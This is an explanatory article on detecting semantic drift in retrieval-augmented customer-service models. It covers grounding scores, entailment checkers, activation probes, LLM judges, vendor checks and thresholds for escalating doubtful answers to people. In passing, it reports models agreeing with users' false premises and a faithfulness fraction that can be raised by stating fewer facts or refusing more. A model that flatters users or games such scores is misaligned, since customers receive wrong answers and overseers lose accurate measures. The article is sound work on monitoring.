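# Semantic drift in deployed language models: checking answers against an approved source and sending doubtful ones to people

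## Approved sources, grounded answers and the meanings of drift

Many organisations use a language model, a program that generates text from patterns it learned in training, to answer questions from their customers and staff. They usually want the answers to come from their own documents, such as the current returns policy or product manual, rather than from whatever the model picked up in training. An organisation's approved source is the current version of the documents it has authorised as the basis for answers. Semantic drift occurs when an answer's meaning departs from that source, whether or not the wording looks similar.

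Controlling drift requires an automatic test that compares answers with the approved documents and a rule for handling answers that score poorly, often by sending them to a person. Neither is much use until it is clear what an answer has to match, and the field's terms for this are inconsistent.

The example throughout is an invented shop with this returns policy: "Unopened items may be returned within 30 days for a refund. Opened items may only be exchanged." A customer writes to ask whether she can return headphones she bought three weeks ago.

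### From question to answer

Most services of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to the model to answer from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) proposed RAG because, when a model answered from its training alone, nobody could trace a statement to its source or had a good way to update the model's information.

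*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a fairly typical way to prepare help articles before anyone asks a question. Software splits the articles into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and tags each document with its product, language and date. Each refresh moves a pointer to the latest snapshot of the collection, so searches no longer reach the older versions, although the company keeps them.

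The headphones question then goes through the same conversion, and the retriever ranks the stored passages by how close their numbers lie to those of the question. The best few go to the model along with the question. (At LinkedIn the search is a tool that the model may call or skip, so a good answer also depends on the call being made.)

What comes back is only a draft. A grounding check now scores its groundedness: whether the passages supplied support everything in it. Many papers call this property faithfulness. The check usually works on claims, the smallest statements that one can verify separately. *An Auditable Symbolic-RAG-Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration* (2026) writes the requirement as a formula, in which r is the answer and D the set of retrieved passages:

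c ∈ Claims(r) ⇒ ∃ d ∈ D : d ⊨ c

For every claim c in the answer, at least one passage d must entail c, meaning that if d is true, c must be true too. A check that applied this formula literally would reject some good answers. If one passage gives a 30-day period and another specifies that the period starts at delivery, "you have 30 days from delivery" follows from the two together but from neither alone.

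A draft that meets the score threshold goes to the customer. If a draft falls short, the service can have the model try again, decline to answer, or escalate by passing the question or the draft to a human. Some products include the retry in the check. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the documentation for a checking service for developers, describes an optional correction step. Given the draft "The patient name is Kevin" and a source with the name Jane, the service rewrites the draft to match the source.

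The customer-support system in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) accepts a quoted snippet only if the same string appears in the source article, ignoring differences in punctuation. A single bad snippet blocks the whole output. This check takes little compute and needs no judgement about meaning, but it doesn't cover the guidance that the system writes in free prose.

Specialists can supply knowledge as well as step in when something goes wrong. *RAGOps* (2025), a paper on operating retrieval-augmented generation systems, treats them as another source that the software can consult, because in fields such as law some relevant knowledge has never been written down.

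### Why tie answers to a source

A modern model could write a plausible returns policy without any documents, but it wouldn't be this shop's policy. LinkedIn uses retrieval for a similar reason. Support knowledge is proprietary and changes all the time, so a model's training is a poor source for it.

Regulated industries also have a legal reason to check answers against an approved source. The US Food and Drug Administration sent more than 200 enforcement letters over drug promotion in 2025, according to *Is AI the missing link in fixing MLR*, Abhi Basu's trade-press article in pharmaphorum on the medical, legal and regulatory review of drug marketing. Basu argues that a company must be able to show which authorised text each public claim came from. He has a commercial interest, having founded a platform for managing approved messaging, but the point about traceability would hold without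 his product.

Retrieving documents does not by itself ensure grounded answers. Retrieved passages can be stale, irrelevant, incomplete, planted by an attacker or badly ranked (*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, 2026). Even with the right passage, a model can still answer from what it learned in training or agree with a user who has the facts wrong. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, tested this with sixteen configurations of freely downloadable models. Each was given a brief of computed facts about a neighbourhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, followed by a false premise that the brief refuted. Over ten repetitions of every case, resistance to the false premise depended more on the model's family and generation than on its size, so a bigger model is not an obvious fix.

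In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use "faithfulness" only for cases where the model relied on the cited document, rather than attaching the citation afterwards to something it would have produced anyway. Up to 57% of citations failed that standard. Whether the shop's model takes "30 days" from the policy or from memory hardly matters while the two agree, but if the policy changes, a model answering from memory could still give the old figure.

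### Grounded answers can be wrong

Here are five replies that the shop's service might draft.

- Answer A: "You can send back an unopened item within 30 days and get your money back. If you have opened it, we can only exchange it."
- Answer B: "You can return unopened items within 60 days for a refund. We only exchange opened items."
- Answer C: "You can return unopened items within 30 days for a refund."
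- Answer D: "You can return unopened items within 30 days. You will get a refund, and return postage is free."
- Answer E: "You can return unopened items within 14 days for a refund. We only exchange opened items." This is a faithful copy of an earlier policy, now expired, which the retriever fetched by mistake.

Groundedness concerns the passages supplied. Correctness is whether the answer is true and right for the person asking. The two come apart in both directions:

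| | Correct for this customer | Incorrect for this customer |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded in the passages supplied | A; C, if her headphones are unopened | C, if she has opened them; E |
| Not grounded in the passages supplied | D, if the shop does pay return postage | B; D, if the shop does not pay |

B is the easy case, since the answer gives a different number from the passage. D has a different problem, because the policy doesn't mention postage. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses the label "contradicted" when the context contains the relevant fact and it differs from the answer, and "unverifiable" when the context lacks that fact.

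Not every tool counts both as failures. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, a testing package that treats an answer as faithful if nothing in it contradicts the context. The systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved documents, and 0.978 without any, because there was nothing to contradict. A check built this way would pass D, including the free postage, so anyone buying a grounding check should ask which definition it uses.

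D may be true. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives the example of an answer about the side effects of aspirin which adds that the drug helps to prevent heart attacks in some patients. The addition is correct but absent from the retrieved text. Older studies disagree on how often unsupported additions are true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the unsupported content in machine-written summaries agreed with world knowledge. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that over 90% of the unsupported content from the best system was false. Current models are far stronger than those summarisers and have much more general knowledge, so the share of true additions has probably risen, but general knowledge does not help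 with details such as one shop's postage terms.

People most often miss the problem with answer C, because everything it says is correct. A customer who has opened the box will send the headphones back and expect her money back. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering in companies, states explicitly that a response can be faithful and still incorrect when it gives only part of what the question needed.

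Santillana measured omissions using Formula 1 race strategy, reconstructed from timing data, because the full list of relevant facts is known. In Portuguese, the model with the highest share of supported claims (0.89) stated only 0.46 of the relevant facts, and it ranked last once the score accounted for omissions. When the prompt told models to state every supportable fact, the average share of relevant facts they stated fell from 0.60 to 0.47. The shop's policy is short enough for someone to list the facts an answer must contain, but a collection of ten thousand help articles is too large for that, so a grounding check against it usually can't detect what is missing.

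E is worse, because the check works as designed and approves the answer. One of Microsoft's own examples has nearly the same problem. The question is "What is the current interest rate?", the draft answer is 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service corrects the draft to 4.5% and drops the date. If the rate has changed since July 2024, the corrected answer is grounded in the source but may be less accurate than the draft. Microsoft gives its customers sound advice to keep their sources up to date, but they have to do that work themselves.

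### Other things called drift

Four of the five answers can drift under the definition above. B and D add to or change what the approved source says. C drifts if it leaves out a sentence that matters. E matches the passages supplied but departs from the current version of the source. Researchers also use "drift" in several narrower or related senses, each of which describes either a special case of departure from the source or a possible cause of it.

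The longest-standing use concerns length. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, trace "semantic drift" to research on text generation, where it described quality that declined as a text went on. They had Llama 2, a Meta model of 2023, write 500 short biographies, split these into single facts and labelled each fact as correct or not. Their drift score looks for the point k that best divides a text into a correct part and an incorrect one:

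SD = max over k of ½ × (share of the first k facts that are correct + share of the remaining facts that are incorrect)

A score of 1 means that all the correct facts come before all the errors. The largest Llama 2 averaged 0.78, and GPT-4 scored about the same, although it got more of its facts right. Spataru and colleagues would expect about 0.5 from a text with no such order, but chance alone will tend to produce a higher score because the formula picks the most favourable split. Their significance test is the better guide, and somewhat more than 40% of the Llama 2 biographies showed a real separation under it. These results concern factual accuracy with no document supplied, in models that are now several generations old. Accuracy has little room to decline in a two-sentence reply about headphones, but such a decline could well be one cause of departures from the source in a long summary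 of an employee handbook.

In drug marketing, drift is a change in the meaning of an approved claim when somebody rewords it. Basu describes how a single adjective can overstate a benefit and how a carefully limited comparison can become absolute, as if "better than drug X in adults over 65" had turned into "better than drug X". He also argues that language models do this more, and less predictably, than human copywriters. He offers no data, but two studies of similar distortions give his claim some support.

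Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. Paraphrasing changed the expressed certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiological ones. The headline figure of 75% comes from a harder task, rewriting a finding as newspaper copy. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Human raters agreed only weakly with one another about such shifts, so the exact rates deserve some caution, though the tendency to raise certainty is harder to dismiss.

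Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined the scope of claims rather than their certainty. They studied 4,900 summaries from ten models that newer ones have since replaced. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles. Explicitly telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad generalisations more likely.

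The two studies conflict on the effect of temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0, the least random setting, cut the odds of overgeneralising by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that always taking the model's most probable next word, which is much the same setting, increased the distortion of certainty. They measured different things in different models, so both may be right, but a team that lowers the temperature to stop drift should test whether that worked.

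This kind of rewording is also hard to catch by measuring how similar two texts are. *When Less is More* (2026) uses "semantic drift" for fluent text that scrambles the relations in its source, as when "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice". The paper studies models that compress and then reconstruct text, a task quite different from customer service, but one result carries over. Across five sizes of Qwen model, a standard measure of semantic similarity stayed at 0.995 or above, while accuracy on questions about who did what to whom fell from 0.83 with the smallest model to 0.69 with the largest.

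Engineers who run these services often use "drift" in another sense, to mean that the same question gets a different answer this month than it did last month. Commey points out that providers sometimes update a model without announcing a new version, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures how far answers vary even between repeated calls to one model. A changed answer can depart from the approved source or correct an earlier departure. If the shop's service gave 60 days in September and gives 30 in October, its answer has changed but now matches the approved source.

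Answer E comes from the reverse case, in which the source changes but the answers do not. Basu's article opens with a shared folder that holds three versions of a drug's approved wording. Two are drafts that nobody formally withdrew, and no one is quite sure which version is current. A retriever searching that folder will return whichever version most resembles the question. What a model learned in training also goes out of date. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models answered questions about a passage less accurately the further its text had moved from the version in their training data, while human readers showed no consistent decline. A grounding check may catch a model that answers from an old policy it remembers, provided the new policy is among the passages supplied. If the passages themselves are old,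 somebody at the shop has to remove last year's policy from the document collection.

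## How a grounding score is computed

A grounding check takes a draft answer, the retrieved passages and usually the customer's question. It returns a number, a yes or no, or a copy of the answer with the doubtful words marked. Several quite different methods can do this, and each tends to miss a different kind of error. Nearly all of them miss the error in answer E, the faithful copy of an expired policy.

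### Similarity between texts

The cheapest method reuses the conversion that retrieval depends on. An embedding model turns the answer and the passage into two lists of numbers, a and b, and software computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the bottom multiplies the arrows' lengths, so that only their directions affect the result. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24, the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25 and the cosine is 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way.

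Two texts with a high cosine are usually about the same subject, but a grounding check also needs to establish that the answer agrees with the source. Answer A rewords the whole policy correctly. Answer B keeps much of the policy's wording but changes one number, and it could easily score higher than A.

BERTScore, a common refinement, also uses the cosine but compares texts token by token (a token is a word or part of one). In *Deepchecks*, Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2026) value it because it can recognise a correct rewording. That would help A, but "30" and "60" are also close in meaning, so B would probably still pass.

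Similarity is better suited to testing whether an answer addresses what the customer asked. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems. The toolkit has a model write several questions that the answer would fit, then averages their cosine similarity to the real question. A reply about repairing headphones would score badly if the customer had asked about returning them. Ragas uses a different method to measure faithfulness.

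### Entailment, one statement at a time

An entailment classifier is a model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether the first entails the second. *MiniCheck* (2024) turns one into a grounding check. For each sentence c in the answer and each passage D, the classifier gives a score M(D, c), and the sentence keeps its best score over all the passages:

support(c) = max over D of M(D, c)

A sentence counts as supported if this exceeds 0.5, unless the user picks another cut-off.

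B's first sentence and D's second should both fail this test, and both get the same label. Entailment classifiers usually separate statements that a passage contradicts from those it doesn't cover, but MiniCheck merges the two because contradictions were rare in its test data. A reviewer at the shop would want to know whether the source contradicts a sentence or just doesn't cover it, because B needs correcting, whereas D may be true.

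Because only the best passage counts, a sentence that relies on two passages can fail unless the software joins them first. The method also scores each sentence alone, so a sentence like "If you have opened it, we can only exchange it" is hard to check without knowing what "it" refers to. Some systems therefore rewrite each sentence before scoring so that it makes sense by itself.

Most of the work behind MiniCheck went into its training data, because existing collections of sentence pairs were too simple. In one procedure, GPT-4 took a claim, wrote two sentences that support it only when combined, and then wrote a document containing both. A new document that left out one of the two sentences served as an example that doesn't support the claim. A second procedure started from documents written by people and deleted one sentence at a time. The supporting and non-supporting documents are so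 similar that a model trained on them can't rely much on matching words between the claim and the document.

The resulting model is small, with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *MiniCheck* reports about the same accuracy as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 is now an old comparison, but the number of checks still affects the cost. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, and comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. MiniCheck avoids many of these checks by scoring whole sentences, and it reached its accuracy without first splitting them into separate facts.

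### Counting supported claims

Ragas does split. A first prompt has a language model break the answer into short statements. A second prompt supplies the passages and the statements, and requests a brief explanation and then a yes or no for each one. The faithfulness score is

F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the passages support. The toolkit's current documentation, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, keeps the same steps and formula. The formula has become fairly standard, and it also appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

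In the same year Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed almost the same fraction for biographies checked against Wikipedia:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ [C supports a], summed over every fact a in A

Here A is the list of facts in the text y, and C is the knowledge source. The bracket equals 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is the average of f over the biographies it wrote, so refusals don't affect it.

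Min and colleagues make three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source neither contradicts nor repeats itself. Wikipedia biographies meet these reasonably well. A shared folder with three versions of a drug's wording doesn't meet the third. The second is also doubtful for the shop, where the number of days matters more than a remark about the colour of the headphones.

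The five answers score as follows if the splitter separates the return period, the refund, the treatment of opened items and the postage. "Worst claim" is 1 if the passages support every claim in the answer and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | Claims made | Claims with support | Average | Worst claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct rewording) | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B (60 days) | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C (omits opened items) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
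| D (adds free postage) | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| E (expired policy) | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |

C gets full marks despite its omission because the fraction counts only claims that the answer makes. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes fewer facts, or declines to answer more often, can score higher. B and D both score 0.67, although B contradicts the policy and D may well be true.

These figures also depend on how the splitter divides an answer into claims. If it treats "You can return unopened items within 60 days for a refund" as a single claim, B has one supported claim out of two, and its score drops to 0.5 even though its wording hasn't changed. A careless split can also lose a condition. If the splitter takes "You will get a refund" from C but leaves out "unopened", the policy doesn't support the resulting claim.

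### One false claim in ten

Suppose the shop's service writes a longer reply with ten claims, nine of them right and one wrongly giving 60 days for returns. The reply scores 9/10 = 0.90. With one false claim among n, the average is 1 − 1/n, so the same mistake lowers it less as the number of claims grows. A rule that stops everything below 0.80 would hold back D because of its postage claim but send out the ten-claim reply with the wrong return period.

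Averaging suits the purpose Min and colleagues designed it for, which is comparing models. They contrast a biography that gets two thirds of its facts right with one that gets only a tenth right. Under a rule that requires support for every fact, both score 0, which doesn't help someone choose between two models. Someone deciding whether to send a single answer to a customer has more reason to care about its worst claim.

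Scoring an answer by its worst claim has a drawback, because every claim gives the check another chance to be wrong. If the check wrongly rejects 2% of good claims, and these errors are independent, it will stop about 6% of sound answers with three claims (1 − 0.98³) and about 18% of those with ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

Gerner and colleagues, most of whom work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software, use both rules. Their software extracts the factual statements from an answer, finds the most relevant passages for each, scores each statement with a small entailment model and averages the results. It also scores the relevance of the retrieved passages and the answer's completeness and safety. The software labels an answer negative if it fails on any of these four scores, and "unknown" if it fails on none but doesn't score high on all of them. The completeness score gives this design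 some chance of catching C. But the software averages the statement scores before it applies the strict rule, so one false claim in a long answer can lower the average too little to cause a failure.

Another objection to the plain average is that it counts all support alike. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, a method for automated reports on computer faults, gives more weight to a claim that rests on a measured value than to one that a model inferred. The score is

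S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρ × W(X) + W(K))

where W adds up the weights of the claims in a group. G holds the grounded claims, U the ungrounded ones and X those that the evidence contradicts. K holds "complementary" claims, which add a different but compatible point of view. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is a penalty for contradictions. Kamelhar includes it so that contradicted claims stay in the calculation, since dropping them would raise the score.

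The formula gives odd results for the shop. With every weight at 1, D has two grounded claims and one ungrounded, so it scores 2/3 = 0.67. B has two grounded claims and one contradicted, so it scores 2/(2 + ρ), which is 0.67 if ρ is 1 and 0.80 if ρ is 0.5. A contradicted claim therefore never lowers the score more than an ungrounded one, and it lowers the score less whenever ρ is below 1. The shop would want contradictions to lower the score more. The evidence weights also have no effect if the judge accepts every claim, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then equal and S is 1, however weak the evidence.

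### Small trained checkers

HHEM, a classifier from the company Vectara, compares a text with its source and labels the text as hallucinated (containing something the source doesn't support) or not. A version of the Ragas documentation offers the open edition, HHEM-2.1-Open, as a replacement for the language model in the second step of the faithfulness score. A language model still splits the answer into claims, but the much smaller HHEM model checks them, which saves money when there are many. When HHEM is used alone on a whole answer, it doesn't show which part is wrong.

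*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trains a checker to mark the unsupported parts of an answer. The checker takes the passages, the question and the answer as one text and gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported. It merges neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a highlighted span. In D the span should be "return postage is free", so a reviewer could go straight to it.

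The training data come from RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model responses in which people marked every unsupported span. One response explains quartiles, the values that divide a dataset into four equal parts. In its source, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The response instead gives "highest 75%", which the annotators marked as unsupported. An error that small is hard to find with a single score for the whole response.

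LettuceDetect comes in two sizes, with 150 million and 396 million parameters, and checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. Later versions cover seven languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic by having a language model write false answers with the errors already labelled, so people don't have to label them. But these invented errors may differ from those a deployed model makes.

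The checker can't flag the fault in C, because a missing sentence leaves nothing to mark. It also treats contradictions and additions alike, although RAGTruth's annotators distinguished them. Because it works from surface evidence, it can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source never said. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) make this last criticism in *Grounding Probes*, and two of the three built LettuceDetect.

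### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input, rather than the model's written output. Earlier probes for this task used the activations of the model that produced the answer, so customers can't use them with models offered only over the internet, whose activations they can't access.

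Rathmayr and colleagues use a second, freely downloadable model as an observer. It processes the passages, the question and the finished answer once and writes nothing. Software takes the hidden states from a layer near the middle, keeps those that belong to the answer's tokens and averages them. (The passages' own tokens would be no help, since they are the same whether the answer is faithful or not.) It then compresses the average to 512 numbers, x, and computes

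P(ungrounded) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to 15,090 RAGTruth responses with human labels.

One pass takes 60 to 198 milliseconds, depending on the size of the observer, compared with 53 to 81 for LettuceDetect on the same hardware. Methods that generate several answers and measure how much they disagree take seconds. Rathmayr and colleagues also tried asking the same observers directly whether the passages left any part of the answer unsupported. This worked much worse than reading the hidden states, though they wrote only one prompt and did not tune it.

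A reviewer can't tell from a probe's score of 0.8 which sentence to check. Averaging over tokens may also dilute the effect of one false claim in a long answer, as averaging over claims does. The probe is specific to one observer, layer and numerical precision. Detection got worse when the team accidentally loaded an observer at the wrong precision. The probe's probabilities are reasonable when about a third of answers are ungrounded, as in RAGTruth, but less so at other rates. For a shop whose model makes mistakes in one answer out of fifty, a score of 0.5 can't be taken as a 50% probability.

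A probe can also work alongside a span detector. The combined score is

s = 0.45 × span score + 0.55 × probe score

with the highest token probability in the answer as the span score. If LettuceDetect gives the postage phrase in D 0.8 and the probe gives the whole answer 0.4, the result is 0.58. On RAGTruth the combination did better than either part alone. The highest token probability works like the worst-claim rule, so this score is part worst case and part average.

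### Language models as judges

A large language model (LLM) judge is a model that grades another model's answer. Ragas uses one to produce its verdicts. A simpler method is to define faithfulness in a single prompt and ask the judge for a score from 0 to 10. Es and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT as a comparison. The results matched people's judgments less often than those from counting claims, and ChatGPT sometimes gave two competing answers the same score.

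Judges can recognise a paraphrase or combine two passages without special training, and they can give reasons in plain language. Judging requires at least one call to a large model for every answer. Gerner and colleagues warn that judgements can shift with the prompt and the choice of model. The judge may also share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the answer. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* that if the retriever fetches a confidently worded but wrong passage, both models may accept it.

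Joseph Breeden of Deep Future Analytics thinks shared bias comes mostly from badly posed questions. His proposal for banks and insurers, *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, starts from the finding that people who watch for rare failures become desensitised and seldom spot them. He recommends using an LLM judge to do the watching. Staff write a list of assertions that should hold for any message that complies with the rules, and the judge compares each sampled message with each assertion and gives a level of agreement. Breeden advises against asking the judge whether a message is "ethical". Compliant messages go to an archive and questionable ones to a dashboard, where a person reviews them.

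The shop's list for return questions might contain these assertions:

- The message gives the return period as 30 days.
- The message explains what happens if the customer has opened the item.
- The message makes no promise about postage.

B fails the first, C fails the second and D fails the third. E also fails the first if the list is up to date. None of the methods above can do this from the passages alone. The list succeeds because a person has already worked out what a good answer must contain.

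Somebody has to do that work for every topic and decide which assertions apply to which questions. For example, a customer who asks about opening hours doesn't need the rule on opened items. Breeden also has the judge check a sample of messages for monitoring. A sampled check can't protect a customer whose message wasn't in the sample, but the lists could also be used to screen every draft before it goes out.

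### Matching names, dates and amounts

Some errors need no model at all. Software can extract "60 days" from answer B, search the policy for it and find nothing. Răduță and colleagues work for the software company FlowX.AI, and their system HALO (Hallucination-Aware Layered Oversight) applies this idea to values that a model has extracted from documents such as insurance claims. Each value gets a confidence score from four tests. For an amount of money it is

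confidence = 0.30 × exact match + 0.40 × label + 0.15 × format + 0.15 × range

The first test is whether the same string appears in the source. The second is whether it stands next to a suitable label, such as "Total Due:". The last two are whether it has the format of a sum of money and whether it falls within a plausible range. A total of €1,234.56 scores 1.00 if it passes all four tests. If the model swaps two digits and gives €1,243.56, the string doesn't appear in the source, so it passes only the format and range tests and scores 0.30. HALO also checks values against one another. The lines of an invoice should add up to the subtotal, and the invoice date should come before the due date.

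These checks take almost no computing time and return the same result every time. Allowing for small differences in formatting makes them less safe. HALO can use a fuzzy match, which scores how similar two strings are, but a wrong figure can still score high. Seven of the eight characters in "1,243.56" line up in order with those of "1,234.56", and "60 days" differs from "30 days" by one character. Fuzzy matching is useful for a name with a missing accent, but a figure should match exactly once the software has put both versions in the same format.

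This method has much less to check in free prose than in an invoice, and HALO's matching was far weaker on ordinary answers in Răduță and colleagues' own test. "Return postage is free" contains no name, date or amount, so D passes. "You can return opened items within 30 days" also passes because "30 days" appears in the policy, although there it applies to unopened items. The label test is meant to catch values used in the wrong role, but a sentence seldom has a label as clear as "Total Due:" beside its numbers.

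### The argument over fixed rules

When a fixed rule stops an answer, someone can point to the rule. Basu, whose article on drug marketing came up earlier, thinks regulated firms need this. He argues that "The AI said it was fine" would not satisfy an inspector from the Food and Drug Administration. He proposes a library with a separate record for each approved claim. Each record holds the authorised wording, the evidence for it, the audiences and countries for which staff may use it, and a history of who wrote, approved and changed it. It also lists forbidden variants, the misstatements that writers and models are most likely to produce. Software then compares each draft with the library, using rules that always give the same output for the same input.

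Basu founded a platform of this kind, so he benefits if firms agree with him. He cites unnamed industry analysts, but no FDA rule, to support strict repeatability.

A list of forbidden phrases covers only what somebody thought to put on it. Suppose the shop forbids "opened items may be refunded" and a dozen similar phrases, and the model drafts "Tried them and didn't like the sound? Send them back and we'll return your money." The draft contradicts the policy but contains none of the forbidden phrases. This problem is worse if, as Basu believes, language models distort claims less predictably than people do, because a list of likely misstatements works best when mistakes are predictable.

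A firm could restrict the model to approved sentences, word for word. This closes the gap and may be the right choice for the central claims in a drug advertisement. In customer service, the model could then do little except pick a sentence, and some customers will ask questions that no approved sentence answers.

Basu wants checks to be both repeatable and explainable, but a firm may need only one of these. A small trained checker with fixed weights is repeatable for practical purposes, because it gives the same score for the same answer and passages, but nobody can show an inspector the rule behind that score. An LLM judge can produce an explanation, but its verdict may change if it is run again. The library is also useful without the fixed rules, since an entailment classifier or an LLM judge could compare drafts with the approved records. Marking a record as expired would also help prevent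 answers like E.

HALO combines the two approaches. The model answers from approved documents inside a fixed workflow, an LLM judge scores its output for groundedness, and the matching checks verify extracted values without a language model. If the output scores too low, the system searches again, declines to answer or escalates.

Răduță and colleagues argue that the miss rates of independent checks multiply. If a judge misses 5% of bad answers and matching misses 40% of those, 2% of bad answers get through. This holds only for errors that both checks can catch. D has no figures to match, so matching catches none of the judge's misses.

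When Răduță and colleagues averaged the matching score with the judge's, the average ranked answers slightly worse than the judge's score alone, because the matching score was the weaker signal. They recommend using learned weights or letting either score stop an answer on its own. The second option would suit the shop, since a return period that appears in no passage should stop B however highly the judge rates it. However, this option would also produce the false alarms of both checks.

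### What the vendors offer

An organisation can also buy a check ready-made. Microsoft's groundedness detection, the service that AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* covers, and Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge* differ in what they return and in who decides how strict to be. (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business.)

| | Microsoft | AWS | Databricks |
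|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Answer and source texts, plus the question for question answering | Answer, reference source and the user's question | A log of one run, including the retrieved context |
| What it returns | Grounded or ungrounded; explanations in a slower mode; a corrected text if requested | A result for grounding and one for relevance to the question | Yes or no, with reasons |
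| Who sets the threshold | No numerical threshold among the listed options | The customer | Nobody, since the result is yes or no |
| Stated limits | Optimised for English; caps on text length and request rate; certain regions only | No conversational use in the Classic tier | The log must contain a retrieval step |

Microsoft recommends its fast mode for live services and its slower mode for development. The fast mode gives no reasons, so a person reviewing a flagged answer has to find the fault alone, unless the organisation also runs flagged answers through the slower mode. Customers can also adjust the check's sensitivity by choosing between a medical and a generic setting, and between summarising and question answering. The correction feature is still in preview.

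Databricks' judge lists which statements have support and which don't, and quotes the relevant context. Databricks' examples run it on stored logs, singly or in batches, which suits testing better than blocking an answer before it reaches a customer. Databricks hosts the default judge model, and customers can substitute another. The judge has no adjustable threshold, so customers change its strictness mainly by swapping the model, and it is hard to predict whether a new model will be stricter or more lenient. Databricks also lets customers run the Ragas faithfulness score with a judge of their choice, or an exact-match test that needs no model.

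AWS lets the customer choose how strict the check is. An example in AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* sets the thresholds for grounding and relevance at 0.6 each, and the service blocks any answer that scores lower on either. On the same page, AWS suggests a higher threshold for financial services and warns that more answers will then fail. The shop would need the Standard tier for a chat service, because the Classic tier doesn't support conversation.

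Customers also choose what happens to an answer that fails. AWS's reference page *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists two actions. BLOCK replaces the answer with a preset message, and NONE lets it through and records the result. Neither sends the answer to a person, so a company that wants a person to review failed answers would have to choose NONE, hold the answer back itself and write its own rule for what to do with the result.

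## Setting the threshold for escalation

A service that holds back doubtful answers needs a threshold for deciding which ones a person should review. The threshold has to limit how many wrong answers reach customers without making reviewers spend too much time approving good ones. Decision theory has a simple rule for balancing these two goals, but it requires a probability, and the scores from grounding checks are not probabilities.

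### The cost of an error and the cost of a review

The theory began with machines that recognised printed characters and other patterns. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when such a machine should reject an input instead of classifying it, given that rejections prevent some errors but also discard some correct results.

The same reasoning works for the shop. Suppose a review costs €4 in staff time and a wrong answer costs €80 in refunds, postage and lost goodwill. Let p be the chance that a draft is wrong and h the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Sending the draft straight out costs 80 × p on average. Reviewing it costs 4, plus 80 × p × (1 − h) for the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

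p × h × cost of an error > cost of a review

If reviewers catch every error, h is 1 and the shop should review any draft whose p is above 4/80 = 5%. If they catch half the errors, the cut-off rises to 4/(0.5 × 80) = 10%. Fewer drafts are worth reviewing when reviewers miss more errors, because each €4 review prevents less harm. The shop can estimate h by planting known errors among the drafts and measuring the share that reviewers find.

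Reviewers can also spoil good drafts. If they spoil 2% of them, the cut-off with h at 0.5 rises again, from 10% to about 13.5%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for choosing between two labels when a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The program assigns a label only if that label's probability is above 1 − c, and otherwise rejects the case. With c at 4/80 = 0.05, the rule reproduces the shop's 5% cut-off for a perfect reviewer. It also adds a second cut-off at a 95% probability of error, above which the service can discard a draft without asking anyone.

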